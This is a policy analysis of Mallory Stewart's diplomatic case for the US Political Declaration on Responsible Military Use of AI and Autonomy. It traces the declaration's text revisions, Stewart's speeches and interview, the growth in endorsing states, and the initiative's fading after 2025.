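# Mallory Stewart's Case for the US Political Declaration on Responsible Military AI

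## What the declaration says and what Stewart's job was

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* is a two-page set of guidelines on how armed forces should build and use AI. US officials wrote it with help from allies, and the State Department issued a first version in February 2023 and a revised one that November. It is not a treaty, and governments join by publicly endorsing it. Mallory Stewart, then an assistant secretary of state, led the bureau responsible for the declaration and argued for it abroad.

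### Stewart's post and the launch

Stewart trained as a lawyer and joined the State Department's legal office in 2002. She later worked as a manager at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, before going to the White House in January 2021 as President Biden's senior director for arms control, disarmament and nonproliferation. She was assistant secretary from April 2022 to January 2025, according to Sandia's *Mallory Stewart*. She now runs the Council on Strategic Risks, a security policy institute in Washington, and is a senior fellow at UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, according to UNIDIR's profile, *Mallory Stewart*.

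Sources give Stewart two titles because the State Department renamed her bureau while she was running it. In April 2023, Sandia (2023) introduced her as head of the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification, and Compliance. A year later, the Arms Control Association's *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control* (2024) described her as leading the "recently renamed" Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability.

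Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary for arms control and international security, not Stewart, unveiled the declaration on 16 February 2023 in The Hague, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea organised. Corder of the Associated Press quoted her as saying, "We have an obligation to create strong norms of responsible behavior," and Reuters' *US issues declaration on responsible use of AI in the military* (2023) reports that she invited all states to join. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, credit the declaration to civilian and military staff in the State and Defense Departments, along with allies and partners. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons, also worked on it. The first version, the U.S. Department of State's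 text of February 2023, was issued in the name of Stewart's bureau.

Before the launch, US officials told reporters that they wanted to draw a contrast with "the more opaque policies of countries like Russia and China" and hoped for backers in Asia and Latin America as well as in NATO, according to Defense One's *US Woos Other Nations for Military-AI Ethics Pact* (2023). At the summit, representatives of 57 governments, including China's, agreed to a separate and much vaguer call to action. Washington had announced no endorsers of its own declaration by late October, as the *American Journal of International Law* noted in *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023). On 1 November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris, on a visit to Britain, named the first 31 countries to join the United States, according to the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces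 New U.S. Initiatives* (2023). The wording had also changed by then, though AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, dates the revised text to 9 November.

### Pentagon origins

Much of the declaration's language came from the Pentagon. In February 2020, after an advisory board had spent 15 months on them, the department adopted five principles for its own AI, which should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The declaration uses almost unaltered the fuller wording in the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, including "explicit, well-defined uses" and steps to "minimize unintended bias". The other source is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which the Pentagon first issued in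 2012 and reissued three weeks before the summit. It governs autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human action once activated. Under the directive, designers must leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". With listed exceptions, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service.

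### The ten measures

The November text ends with definitions, though its drafters concede that people interpret the terms differently. It defines artificial intelligence as the ability of machines to do things that "would otherwise require human intelligence", such as recognising patterns, making predictions and generating recommendations. Autonomy is a spectrum and involves "a system operating without further human intervention after activation". Both definitions are broad. Steene and Jenks insist that "military AI capabilities" covers more than weapons, including payroll, recruitment, intelligence analysis and software that helps commanders make decisions. Kahn (2024), in *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use*, saw this breadth as a main attraction, since earlier international talks had dealt almost entirely with lethal autonomous weapons. The loose definitions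 also let the drafters avoid a dispute over what counts as an autonomous weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, was still describing that disagreement in July 2026.

The measures themselves carry the letters A to J.

**Compliance with law (A and B).** Governments should ensure that their armed forces adopt the principles, and should take steps "such as legal reviews" to keep their use of AI within international law, especially international humanitarian law, the rules on conduct in war. They should also consider how AI could help protect civilians. Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of armed conflict, pointed out after the February launch that some of this was already law: states must review new weapons, and a commander who brings a destructive AI system into battle must understand how it is likely to behave. In comments reproduced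 in Duke University's *The law and the U.S.’ new declaration on military uses of AI* (2023), he worried that governments would see such duties on a non-binding list and conclude that they were optional. He wanted a caveat to rule out that reading. The November text has a firmer general statement that military AI must comply with applicable international law, but it does not include the caveat.

Under measure C of the declaration, senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of systems with "high-consequence applications", whether or not the systems are weapons. Each government decides for itself what counts as high-consequence. Steene and Jenks give the two-stage approval in Directive 3000.09 as an example of this oversight.

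**Bias (D).** Governments should take "proactive steps to minimize unintended bias". Steene and Jenks explain that the measure specifies "unintended" because an army might deliberately bias its promotion software towards officers with language skills. They chose "minimize" over "eliminate" because nobody can eliminate bias completely.

Measures E, F and G cover people and records. Relevant personnel should exercise "appropriate care". Those who use a system or approve its use need enough training to understand its limits and resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Developers should work with methods, data and documentation that the country's own defence staff can inspect and audit. Measure F gives outsiders no such access, as Steene and Jenks state, so a foreign government could not use it to check a neighbour's compliance.

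**Defined uses and testing (H and I).** Every system should have an explicit purpose, and engineers should build it for that purpose. The two measures are linked because testers need to know what a system is for before they can tell whether it works. Testing should be rigorous and continue throughout the system's life. If a system keeps learning in use, someone has to make sure that its safety features have not degraded.

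**Deactivation (J).** Governments should have safeguards against failure, such as the ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or switch off a system that doesn't behave as intended. Steene and Jenks cite the automatic self-destruct systems on space rockets, which react much faster than a person watching a screen.

Six of the ten measures contain the word "appropriate" or "appropriately". There is a good reason for this, since a payroll program does not need the testing a missile does. Steene and Jenks read the word as a way of matching effort to risk. But it also lets each government decide how much effort is enough.

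### From twelve practices to ten measures

The February version listed twelve "best practices", which Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reprinted in full. The revision reordered and reworded ten of them. It moved the promise of further talks to a closing list of commitments and dropped the practice on nuclear weapons. Kahn describes this as consolidating twelve principles into ten, though hardly any were merged.

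| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | AI "will only be used" in line with legal obligations | "Only" deleted; protection of civilians added |
| Senior review | Covers "all" high-consequence systems | "All" deleted; oversight to be effective and appropriate |
| Principles | States "adopt, publish, and implement" principles | Armed forces "adopt and implement" these principles |
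| Care by personnel | Includes "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Phrase deleted |
| Bias | "Deliberate steps" | "Proactive steps" |
| Records | "Auditable" | Also "transparent", but to the state's own defence personnel |
| Training | Understand the system's limits | Automation bias added |
| Defined uses | Explicit and well-defined | Unchanged |
| Systems that keep learning | Monitoring required | Monitoring is one possible method |
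| Deactivation | Systems should have an off switch by design | An off switch is one example of a safeguard |
| Nuclear weapons | Human control and involvement | No mention |
| Further talks | Listed as a practice, with exports on the agenda | A commitment of endorsing states; exports deleted |

Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, considered every change except the nuclear one either an improvement or very minor. That assessment is fair for the changes on bias, records and training, and "proactive" is also the word NATO uses in its own AI principles, but it is too generous for the rest. The revised text drops "appropriate levels of human judgment", the central phrase of Directive 3000.09, although measure G still expects trained people to make "context-informed judgments". An off switch, previously a design requirement, is now only an example. The February text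 also had endorsing states discuss how to apply the practices to the AI they sell abroad, which the November text omits.

The biggest cut was the practice on nuclear weapons. Under the February version, states were to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* records that the United States, France and Britain had already made the same commitment in August 2022, in a joint paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. US officials emphasized the new step of asking all other countries to adopt it. One told reporters before the launch that it was a key aspect of the declaration, and DefenseScoop put it in the headline of *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI*. As late as the UN General Assembly in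 the autumn of 2023, Jenkins was urging even countries without nuclear weapons to adopt the nuclear norm. "The more countries we can have adopt them, the better," she said in VOA's *The Road to Responsible AI in the Military Arena*.

Those countries seem to have been the ones that objected. According to Depp, many signatories were reluctant to agree to limits on nuclear weapons because they thought this would legitimise the weapons. He names no governments, so this explanation rests on his word, but it fits the long-standing position of many non-nuclear states. The United States kept its own policy but gave up a way to bring in other countries. Depp notes that India, Pakistan and Israel had neither endorsed the declaration nor made their own statements about human control. He and Kahn both wanted the nuclear powers to take up the matter separately.

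Deleting the practice resolved a legal question raised in Duke University's commentary about whether requiring human control only for nuclear weapons might imply that other weapons didn't need it. Nobody can draw that inference now, but the declaration no longer explicitly requires human control for any particular class of weapon.

### What an endorsing state takes on

The measures are things that states "should" do. The declaration then gives a shorter list of things that endorsing states "will" do: implement the measures, announce their commitment, release "appropriate information" about how they are carrying it out, support other efforts towards lawful and responsible use, keep talking to one another, and refine the measures and promote them, including to governments that have not joined.

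None of this creates a legal obligation. Steene and Jenks say the declaration neither adds to international law nor changes states' existing obligations under it. The official US goals they quote include preserving states' right to self-defence and their ability to develop military AI. They do argue that measure A requires real work inside defence ministries. But the text contains no deadline, reporting format, penalty or verification, which in arms control means a way for the parties to check on one another. A government that endorses the declaration and then does nothing breaks a public promise, but it breaks the law only if a measure it ignores was already legally binding.

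A clear majority of governments in the UN expert talks on autonomous weapons wanted a binding treaty instead, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use*. The United States opposed one.

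## The first speeches, in South Africa and Geneva, May 2023

The declaration is not legally binding, so the case for it depends on whether a public promise can change what armed forces do. Stewart argued that it could in a lecture in Cape Town on 8 May 2023. The declaration had been launched less than three months earlier, and the United States had not yet announced any endorsers. On 25 May she spoke to diplomats in Geneva about the benefits and risks of military AI.

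### The Cape Town lecture

Stewart gave the lecture during a week-long trip to South Africa and Egypt. She met members of parliament and visited the military academy in Saldanha that day, then spoke in the evening at the South African Institute of International Affairs, a foreign policy research body. According to the trip notice in allAfrica (2023), she was then to discuss emerging technology, nonproliferation, risk reduction and space with the foreign ministry in Pretoria.

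*Lecture at the South African Institute of International Affairs* (Stewart, 2023) contains very little about AI. Two of its 45 bullet points describe the declaration, and a third makes a general point about declarations and resolutions. Most of the rest concern Russia, China and nuclear weapons. Stewart condemned the invasion of Ukraine and Russia's failure to comply with New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear forces. She also warned that China could have 1,500 warheads by 2035 and defended US nuclear policy.

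She also asked South Africa to tell Russia to respect the UN Charter and return to compliance with New START, and to press China to be more open about its arsenal. She did not ask it in the lecture to endorse the declaration, which the United States had simply "offered", though she may have done so in the discussion afterwards or in Pretoria. The lecture was mostly about nuclear weapons, so it is also odd that she did not mention the declaration's practice on human control of them, which was still in the text at the time.

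### How public norms could deter

Stewart's points on AI were part of a broader discussion of how countries can reduce the risk of war when other nuclear powers will not engage. One way, she said, was "collective definition of responsible behaviors", or norm building. She admitted that "it is difficult to go forward on norms when Russia is going backwards."

In Stewart's argument, states that already want to control a risk first agree on conduct that benefits all of them, then make the agreement public by endorsing a declaration or voting for a UN resolution. Everyone can then see which governments accept the standard, and Stewart said this makes it easier for those governments to coordinate. She did not explain why, but presumably governments that have already called something irresponsible can respond to it without first arguing over whether it was wrong. A state that does it anyway becomes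 isolated, and the prospect of isolation may deter others.

Stewart called this "normative deterrence". Deterrence usually means threatening an opponent with damage, as nuclear powers do, but here the threat is broad public condemnation. She also gave the declaration another purpose that does not depend on shaming anyone, which was to increase transparency and communication so that countries do not start or escalate a conflict by accident.

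Two other passages of the lecture show how much support a norm may need from states. Russia invaded Ukraine in violation of the UN Charter, which is binding law that every UN member has accepted. Stewart said that getting more states to condemn the invasion and "impose consequences" for it would make future aggressors think twice, but the declaration provides for no consequences.

Her other example was chemical weapons. She said member states of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons had succeeded in deterring their use. When Russia's veto blocked action at the UN, they set up a team to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. After the 2018 attempt to kill the Skripals, they added two families of Novichok nerve agents to the Chemical Weapons Convention's list of chemicals. Unlike the declaration, this norm was based on a treaty and had investigators who could identify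 violators.

### The anti-satellite model

Stewart's main model for the declaration was the campaign against destructive anti-satellite missile tests. In such a test, a country destroys a satellite with a missile fired from the ground, leaving debris in orbit. Russia's 2021 test produced about 1,500 trackable fragments and endangered the seven people aboard the International Space Station, two of them Russian, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *U.N. Approves Resolution Not to Conduct Destructive ASAT Tests*.

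The United States drafted a UN resolution against these tests, and the General Assembly adopted it on 7 December 2022. Stewart told her audience that "South Africa and over 155 countries" had voted for it. The official record shows exactly 155 votes in favour, including South Africa's, with nine against and nine abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing*, 2022). The resolution calls on states not to carry out such tests and to contribute to legally binding instruments against an arms race in space (Via Satellite, 2022). It is not itself legally binding (Foye and Hernández, *UN First Committee Calls for ASAT Test Ban*, 2022).

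In the lecture, Stewart called this public condemnation "an effective means to reduce the risk that it will continue". Only five months had passed since the vote, so she had little evidence yet that it worked. The resolution also lacked support from three of the countries whose support mattered most. Russia and China voted against it, and India abstained. Those three and the United States are the only countries that have destroyed satellites in tests of this kind.

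Stewart told the Arms Control Association that by April 2024, 37 countries had made a national statement of their own or passed some type of domestic legislation. That is less than a quarter of the 155, and her figure does not separate the statements from the laws, which are much harder to reverse. Still, 37 is a better guide than 155 to how much support the declaration could get, because a vote for the resolution commits a government to little, while endorsing the declaration means making a commitment about its own armed forces.

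That interview also showed how narrow a norm can be. In February 2024, the Biden administration had said that Russia was believed to be pursuing another anti-satellite weapon, possibly one with a nuclear explosive device. Russia denied it. Stewart spoke of the danger of placing a weapon in orbit, which the 2022 resolution does not address because it deals with missiles launched from the ground. A government could therefore comply fully with the norm on tests and still build a worse weapon.

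The biggest problem with applying the comparison to AI, though, is that outsiders can't easily see how an army uses it. Stewart told the Arms Control Association that the anti-satellite effort was a good place to begin because it was "to a large degree verifiable", since others can see the missile come up from the earth and create debris. With AI, an army might buy targeting software, skip most of the testing and give its operators an afternoon of training. If a strike then killed the wrong people, outsiders would see a ruined building but couldn't tell whether software chose the target, whether an officer checked it, or whether somebody made an ordinary mistake. The army would hold the records that could answer these questions, and the declaration gives outsiders no access to them.

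Journalists can sometimes find out more. The interviewers asked Stewart about reports that Israel was using an AI system called Lavender to identify targets in Gaza without careful human review. She said she could not speak specifically to the reports, and answered in general terms about preventing automation bias. Her caution may reflect Israel's close partnership with the US as well as any doubt about the facts. Either way, a detailed public allegation did not lead to the kind of condemnation her argument relies on.

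Even with full access to the records, AI would be harder to judge than a missile test. Observers can establish whether a test took place, but a critic and a government could agree on all the facts about an AI system and still dispute whether the government had met a standard as vague as "appropriate". The incentives also differ. Debris threatens everyone who uses the same orbits, including the country that made it, while badly tested targeting software mainly threatens the people in one war, although an accidental escalation could spread further.

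The comparison works better for cooperation than for deterrence. Governments can see who has endorsed the declaration and who has published a policy, and those that want to use AI carefully can learn from one another without inspections. Isolating an offender is harder because someone must first detect the violation. Isolation also deters powerful states only if they mind being left out, and there is reason to doubt that they do. Neither the United States nor China endorsed the text from the third REAIM summit, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore.

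### South Africa's response

South Africa was a good test of whether support for one norm would carry over to another. It had voted for the anti-satellite resolution but had not joined the call to action at the first REAIM summit in February 2023. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* lists it among the notable absences, with Brazil, India and Israel. Since South Africa had stayed out of that vague text, it was unlikely to be quick to join a more detailed one written in Washington.

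South Africa is missing from the State Department's November 2023 list of endorsing states, in *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. A little later, Zawya's *Washington rallies East African countries to sign up to responsible use* counted only four African countries among 50 endorsers: Libya, Malawi, Morocco and Liberia. Palayer and Bruun (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, put the total at 58 at the end of 2024 but do not name the countries, so their figure does not rule out a later South African endorsement.

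Some South African politicians wanted a stronger instrument. Annelie Lotriet, speaking for the country's delegation at an assembly of the Inter-Parliamentary Union in Luanda, called for a legally binding ban on autonomous weapons outside human control, the Parliament of South Africa reported. She wanted the ban to be "clear, unambiguous and effectively enforced", qualities the declaration arguably lacks. She spoke for a parliamentary delegation, not the government. But her statement suggests that Stewart's offer might have had little appeal partly because people who want a ban on a class of weapons may see little use in voluntary guidelines for every military use of AI.

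South African specialists did join the wider discussion. *Shaping Responsible Military AI* (Dalton, 2024) reports that an expert commission, which the Dutch government had launched at the first REAIM summit, met in Stellenbosch in November 2024. The defence AI research unit at Stellenbosch University's Faculty of Military Science co-hosted the meeting. The commission was a Dutch initiative, however, and the meeting is not evidence of what effect Stewart's visit had.

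### The Geneva remarks

On 25 May 2023, Stewart addressed a session on new types of weapons of mass destruction at the Conference on Disarmament, the standing forum in Geneva where states negotiate arms control treaties by consensus. This account of her speech relies entirely on short passages quoted in *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use*, in the *American Journal of International Law*. The passages convey several of her points but not their order or how much weight she gave each, and none of them mentions the declaration.

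The speech came soon after a meeting of the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, where the United States and six other countries had proposed draft articles on how the existing law of war applies to such weapons. The group adopted neither these nor the competing proposals, and agreed only on four sets of non-binding conclusions.

In Geneva, Stewart described how AI could help armed forces. Better data analysis could improve logistics and support decisions. It could also give commanders a clearer picture of a battlefield, helping them avoid unintended attacks and harm fewer civilians. She said more accurate and precise force could help armies carry out the legal protections for civilians. AI could also assist arms control by helping to "solve complex verification challenges" and by giving states more confidence that others were keeping their commitments.

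These are possibilities, and whether civilians benefit depends on the number of strikes as well as their accuracy. A commander with better information may hit the wrong building less often, but may also find many more targets and order many more strikes. Using AI to check compliance with other agreements is a different task from checking how an army uses AI, and the quoted passages describe no method for the latter.

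Stewart also acknowledged the risks. AI can produce information that is inaccurate, lacks context or is "completely made up". Developers may design a system poorly or test it too little, and its users may not understand its limits or the situations it suits. The journal adds that such failures could lead forces to mistake civilians for lawful targets or to use disproportionate force, but this is its own conclusion, not a quotation from her.

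In Cape Town, Stewart had talked about deterring "bad actors", but the dangers she described in Geneva are mostly failures of competence. Training and testing might help an operator spot a made-up answer. The threat of isolation will not, because an operator who believes the answer has not decided to defy a norm. Public pressure could still push a government to pay for training and testing, but for these risks the declaration is more useful as guidance for armies willing to follow it than as a deterrent.

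## The first meeting of endorsing states, March 2024, and the search for more

For more than eight months after the launch in The Hague, the United States was the only country to have publicly endorsed the declaration. The total then rose to 46 in mid-November 2023 and 54 the following March, when the endorsing states met for the first time, at the University of Maryland. Stewart gave the opening speech. A second meeting was due in 2025, but there is no public sign that it took place.

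### A closed meeting in San Francisco

On 25 October 2023, a week before Washington announced the first endorsers, Stewart met AI companies, researchers and security specialists in San Francisco. The only public account is *IST Hosts Convening on Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from the Institute for Security and Technology, the policy institute that hosted the meeting. Participants spoke under the Chatham House rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. They discussed AI safety and security, the military significance of large language models and of systems made up of several AI agents, ideas for AI arms control, and confidence-building measures, which are steps that rival states take to reassure one another.

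The account names no companies and attributes no remarks to Stewart. The institute says meetings like this inform the State Department's policy on responsible military AI, but it gives no example. The institute had already worked with Stewart's bureau on the risks of using AI in nuclear command and control.

Consulting industry made practical sense because armies buy AI from companies. The declaration's commitments apply to governments, but a defence ministry can hardly audit a system's data and design records if the supplier won't hand them over.

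### How the total grew

Sources differ slightly on how many states had joined, mostly because some count the United States and others don't. On 1 November 2023, Vice President Harris named 31 countries that had joined the United States, so Steene and Jenks give a total of 32. The think tank CNAS's *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails* gives a total of 31, apparently including the United States.

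On 13 November the State Department announced, in *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, that the United States had joined 45 endorsing states, which makes 46. Fox Business' *US initiative for 'responsible' military use of AI picks up support* also counts 45 foreign governments plus the United States. Vergun (2023), in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, a Pentagon news article from 22 November, gives 47 and attributes the figure to the State Department's announcement the week before. Either another government had joined in the meantime or the United States was counted twice.

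The later figures are easier to reconcile. Michael Horowitz, then a deputy assistant secretary of defense, put the number of endorsing states at 51 in January 2024, including the United States, according to DefenseScoop's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new ‘responsible AI’ declaration*. The total was 53 shortly before the Maryland meeting and rose to 54 when another government endorsed the declaration there. In late October 2024, Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defense secretary, spoke of almost 60, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Hicks Highlights DOD's Commitment to Responsible AI Use*. Palayer and Bruun give 58 for the end of that year, the latest total available.

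If the count of 58 also includes the United States, eight governments joined in the four months before the meeting and only four in the nine months after it. The meeting was supposed to help bring in more countries, but most of those that joined had already done so.

### Two days at the University of Maryland

The meeting took place on 19 and 20 March 2024 and had 161 participants from 60 countries, some of them online, according to the University of Maryland's *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI*. The State and Defense Departments organised it with the university's Center for International and Security Studies. Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024) divides the 60 into 46 endorsing governments, including the United States, and 14 observers that had not joined. Eight endorsing states therefore took no part. The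 number of endorsing states rose by only four afterwards, so most of the observers must still have been outside the declaration at the end of the year.

In her keynote, Stewart said it was fitting for the delegates to meet on a campus and start putting the declaration into practice at "an institution itself engaged in cutting-edge technical work on AI" rather than in a more traditional diplomatic setting. According to the university, the State Department also wanted to symbolise cooperation between governments and other sectors. Outside speakers included Paul Lopata, a university researcher, who discussed the difficulty of governing technologies with both civilian and military uses. Ted Lieu, a member of Congress, warned that algorithms "are not designed to seek the truth" and that even developers cannot fully explain the most advanced models.

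Much of the agenda came from the Pentagon. Its staff presented the Responsible AI Toolkit, a set of online tools released in November 2023 to help defense officials apply the department's AI principles. Stewart called the presentation "amazing" and told Breaking Defense that it was "really, really useful" to have the toolkit's chief architect, Matthew Kuan Johnson, answer questions. Johnson said afterwards that governments needed tests and measurements to show that they were following the principles. Publishing the results would give outsiders some evidence of what an army was doing, although the army would still choose what to publish.

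South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands described their own policies. Delegates also raised unintended bias several times, which in war can mean software that mistakes civilians for fighters. Stewart said of the Americans, "we don't have a monopoly on good ideas." Madeline Mortelmans, the acting assistant secretary of defense who gave the second day's keynote, made a similar point about Ukraine's experience of using AI in combat. She also insisted that the declaration was "not just a piece of paper".

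Stewart defended having a separate forum for these talks. The week of the meeting, the UN General Assembly adopted a US-led resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which the American sponsors had deliberately limited to non-military uses. She welcomed the resolution and thought civilian and military discussions could inform each other. But the UN brings together all countries on all issues, and the REAIM summits include activists and other outside groups. Under the declaration, governments could talk among themselves about "the challenges that they're experiencing".

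She had a point, since an official is more likely to admit that a system failed its tests when no journalist or campaigner is in the room. But the closed format fits poorly with her argument in Cape Town, which relied on public commitments to isolate governments that misbehaved. After a private meeting, outsiders know who attended but little about whether anyone's practice improved.

### Three working groups

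The delegates set up three groups to continue the work until the next annual meeting. The groups took on nine of the ten measures, all except the one that armed forces adopt the principles.

The United States and Bahrain led the group on assurance, which covers defined uses, testing and safeguards such as an off switch. Mortelmans said the Americans chose this technical work because they had "particular comparative advantage" in it. Stewart told Breaking Defense that defining a system's purpose sounds very basic but is easy to get wrong. Her examples were lawyers fined for submitting briefs that cited cases ChatGPT had invented, and her own children's failed attempts to do their homework with it. "The risks in a military context are catastrophic," she said. The examples suit the measure because a general-purpose chatbot has no single defined use to test it against.

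Canada and Portugal led the accountability group, which covered training, appropriate care, and documentation that a country's own defence staff can audit. Austria alone led the oversight group, which covered legal reviews, supervision by senior officials, and bias. Austria also sponsored the UN General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons, so at least one government saw no conflict between helping to run the US initiative and pursuing the issue at the UN.

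Before the meeting, an unnamed State Department official described a longer-term plan, according to Breaking Defense's *40-plus countries convening next week to thrash out ‘responsible AI’*. Other endorsing states would host annual meetings indefinitely. Between meetings, smaller groups would hold workshops, exchanges and wargames, then report back so that the full membership could record the lessons and set the next year's agenda.

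It is hard to tell how much of this happened. The declaration's supporters held an event at the UN on 29 October 2024 called "Delivering Concrete Solutions". UN Web TV's notice mentions expert exchanges, shared practices and capacity-building (helping governments acquire the skills and institutions they lack), but doesn't name the speakers or any finished product. None of the three groups seems to have published its results. There is also no sign of a second plenary, so they may never have had a meeting to report to.

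### Who joined and who stayed out

More than half of the endorsing states in March 2024 were European, according to Depp, but others were from Asia, Africa, Latin America and Oceania. The endorsers included close US allies such as Britain, Japan, Australia and South Korea, as well as Singapore, Bahrain, Libya, Malawi, Liberia and the Dominican Republic. Ukraine, which was already using AI in a war, had also endorsed the declaration. Few Arab or Muslim-majority countries had joined.

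China, Russia, India and Israel had not joined by then, and none is known to have joined since. Other states that had not joined included Pakistan, Iran, North Korea, Brazil and Saudi Arabia. Depp thought Washington should give top priority to countries like Norway, a NATO member that had not yet joined, and the Philippines, where the US hoped to base autonomous systems. Allies that distrust such systems might refuse to operate alongside them.

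In Blaze Media's *U.S. to hold a meeting with dozens of allies*, Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, praised the State Department for pressing ahead but objected that the countries he worried about most would not be at the Maryland meeting. Depp supported the declaration but made a related criticism. He argued that talking only to governments that already agree "does little to change behavior", and he wanted Washington to concentrate on undecided countries in Latin America, Africa and Southeast Asia.

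China's absence may have reflected policy as much as poor relations. Analysts told Amber Wang of the *South China Morning Post* in November 2023 that Beijing was more interested in multilateral discussions than in limiting its military options. China endorsed the call to action at the first REAIM summit but, along with India and Israel, declined to endorse the text of the second, in Seoul in September 2024. The organisers did not invite Russia, because it had invaded Ukraine.

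The recorded replies to this objection all come from Stewart's colleagues. Horowitz and the unnamed State Department official both said the membership went beyond the "usual suspects", and the official was pleased with its "breadth and depth". The official added that talks on autonomous weapons would remain divided, but that this was no reason to give up progress elsewhere. Horowitz pointed to a separate conversation with China, which Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed to in November 2023.

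China's absence doesn't make it less useful for Malawi or Bahrain to learn how to test a system before buying it. But it does weaken the deterrence that Stewart had hoped for, because the governments with most reason to fear isolation were among many that had not endorsed the declaration. Hicks also said the values behind the declaration would "set us apart from our strategic competitors", which makes the standard harder for those competitors to accept.

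More governments were willing to support a general UN text. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Dutch and South Korean resolution on military AI by 159 votes to two, with Russia and North Korea against, according to Palayer and Bruun. China, India and Israel neither opposed it nor abstained. Such a vote commits a government to little, but the resolution also led to a consultation. China, Russia, India and Israel, which had not endorsed the declaration, all sent their views by the deadline of 11 April 2025, but the United States did not, according to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025).

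### After January 2025

Stewart left office on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to the presidency, and the State Department abolished her former post on 11 July. The new administration does not appear to have formally withdrawn from the declaration, but it seems to have let the work lapse.

Horowitz had helped to promote the declaration at the Pentagon, and Lauren Kahn had written in its favour. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* (February 2026), they referred to capacity-building "previously done" under the declaration and suggested that the REAIM process absorb it. They wanted middle powers such as the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain to lead, whether or not Washington and Beijing took part.

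REAIM was itself losing support. Spain hosted the third summit that month, after a postponement from September 2025, and only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed its closing text, compared with about 60 at each earlier summit. Neither the United States nor China endorsed it. China had also rejected the Seoul text, so the American refusal was the bigger change. Several attendees said that strained relations between the United States and Europe had made other countries hesitate too, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Jin, an analyst cited in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, said that each power fears the other will cheat because rules on secret military capabilities are very hard to verify.

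The American position changed more sharply at the UN. Stewart had wanted to isolate states that rejected responsible behaviour, but in December 2025 the United States was one of only five states to vote against a new resolution on military AI. The others were Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi, and 167 states voted for it. The resolution mainly set up three days of informal discussions in Geneva. The United States also opposed that year's resolution on autonomous weapons, after supporting the previous one. Palayer, Bruun and Vincent Boulanin attribute the reversal on autonomous weapons partly to the change of administration.

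The Pentagon's priorities have changed as well. A strategy of January 2026 created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by statute, and it called for adopting the most advanced AI models within 30 days of release, according to Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. A presidential memorandum in June listed assurance among its four main aims but did not make any office responsible for it or fund it. Kane and Chaudhry support faster adoption but warn that testing advanced models once before use is no longer enough, because the models perform many tasks and change constantly.

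A waiver does not in itself violate the declaration, because each government decides what testing is "appropriate". But a 30-day deadline leaves little time for the rigorous testing that endorsing states promised, and a general-purpose model fits poorly with the measure that calls for explicit, well-defined uses. The working group that the United States had chosen to lead covered both subjects.

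## Why not a treaty? The interview of April 2024

A new administration can neglect a voluntary text without breaking any law, and many governments had wanted a treaty from the start. On 4 April 2024, Stewart explained most fully why the United States had chosen a voluntary declaration instead, in an interview with Daryl Kimball, executive director of the Arms Control Association, and Carol Giacomo, who edited its magazine, *Arms Control Today*. The magazine published an edited transcript that May. Most of the conversation concerned Russia, China and nuclear weapons, and only the last three questions were about AI.

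### Stewart's three arguments

Two of her reasons were specific to AI. First, nobody agrees on what AI is. She asked whether the term meant machine learning or something else, and said governments had to understand that before they could put it in a treaty. Second, the technology changes so quickly that a treaty written for today's systems might not fit next week's.

She compared this with the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members can update its lists of chemicals, called schedules. Stewart thought this was a good arrangement. Her point seems to have been that members can revise the lists because they agree on what a chemical is, while governments have no such agreement about AI.

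Stewart made her third argument earlier in the interview, in an answer about space. She said a treaty is "unenforceable" if its members don't agree on what its terms mean, and that there must also be a way to check compliance. Her example was a draft treaty against placing weapons in space, which Russia and China have promoted for years. It has no accepted definition of a weapon in space, and she saw no way to verify it. The difficulty is real, since a satellite that can grab and repair another satellite can also disable one. Stewart was not talking about AI at that point, but she had introduced the subject as "emerging technologies with strategic effects", so it is reasonable to apply the argument to AI.

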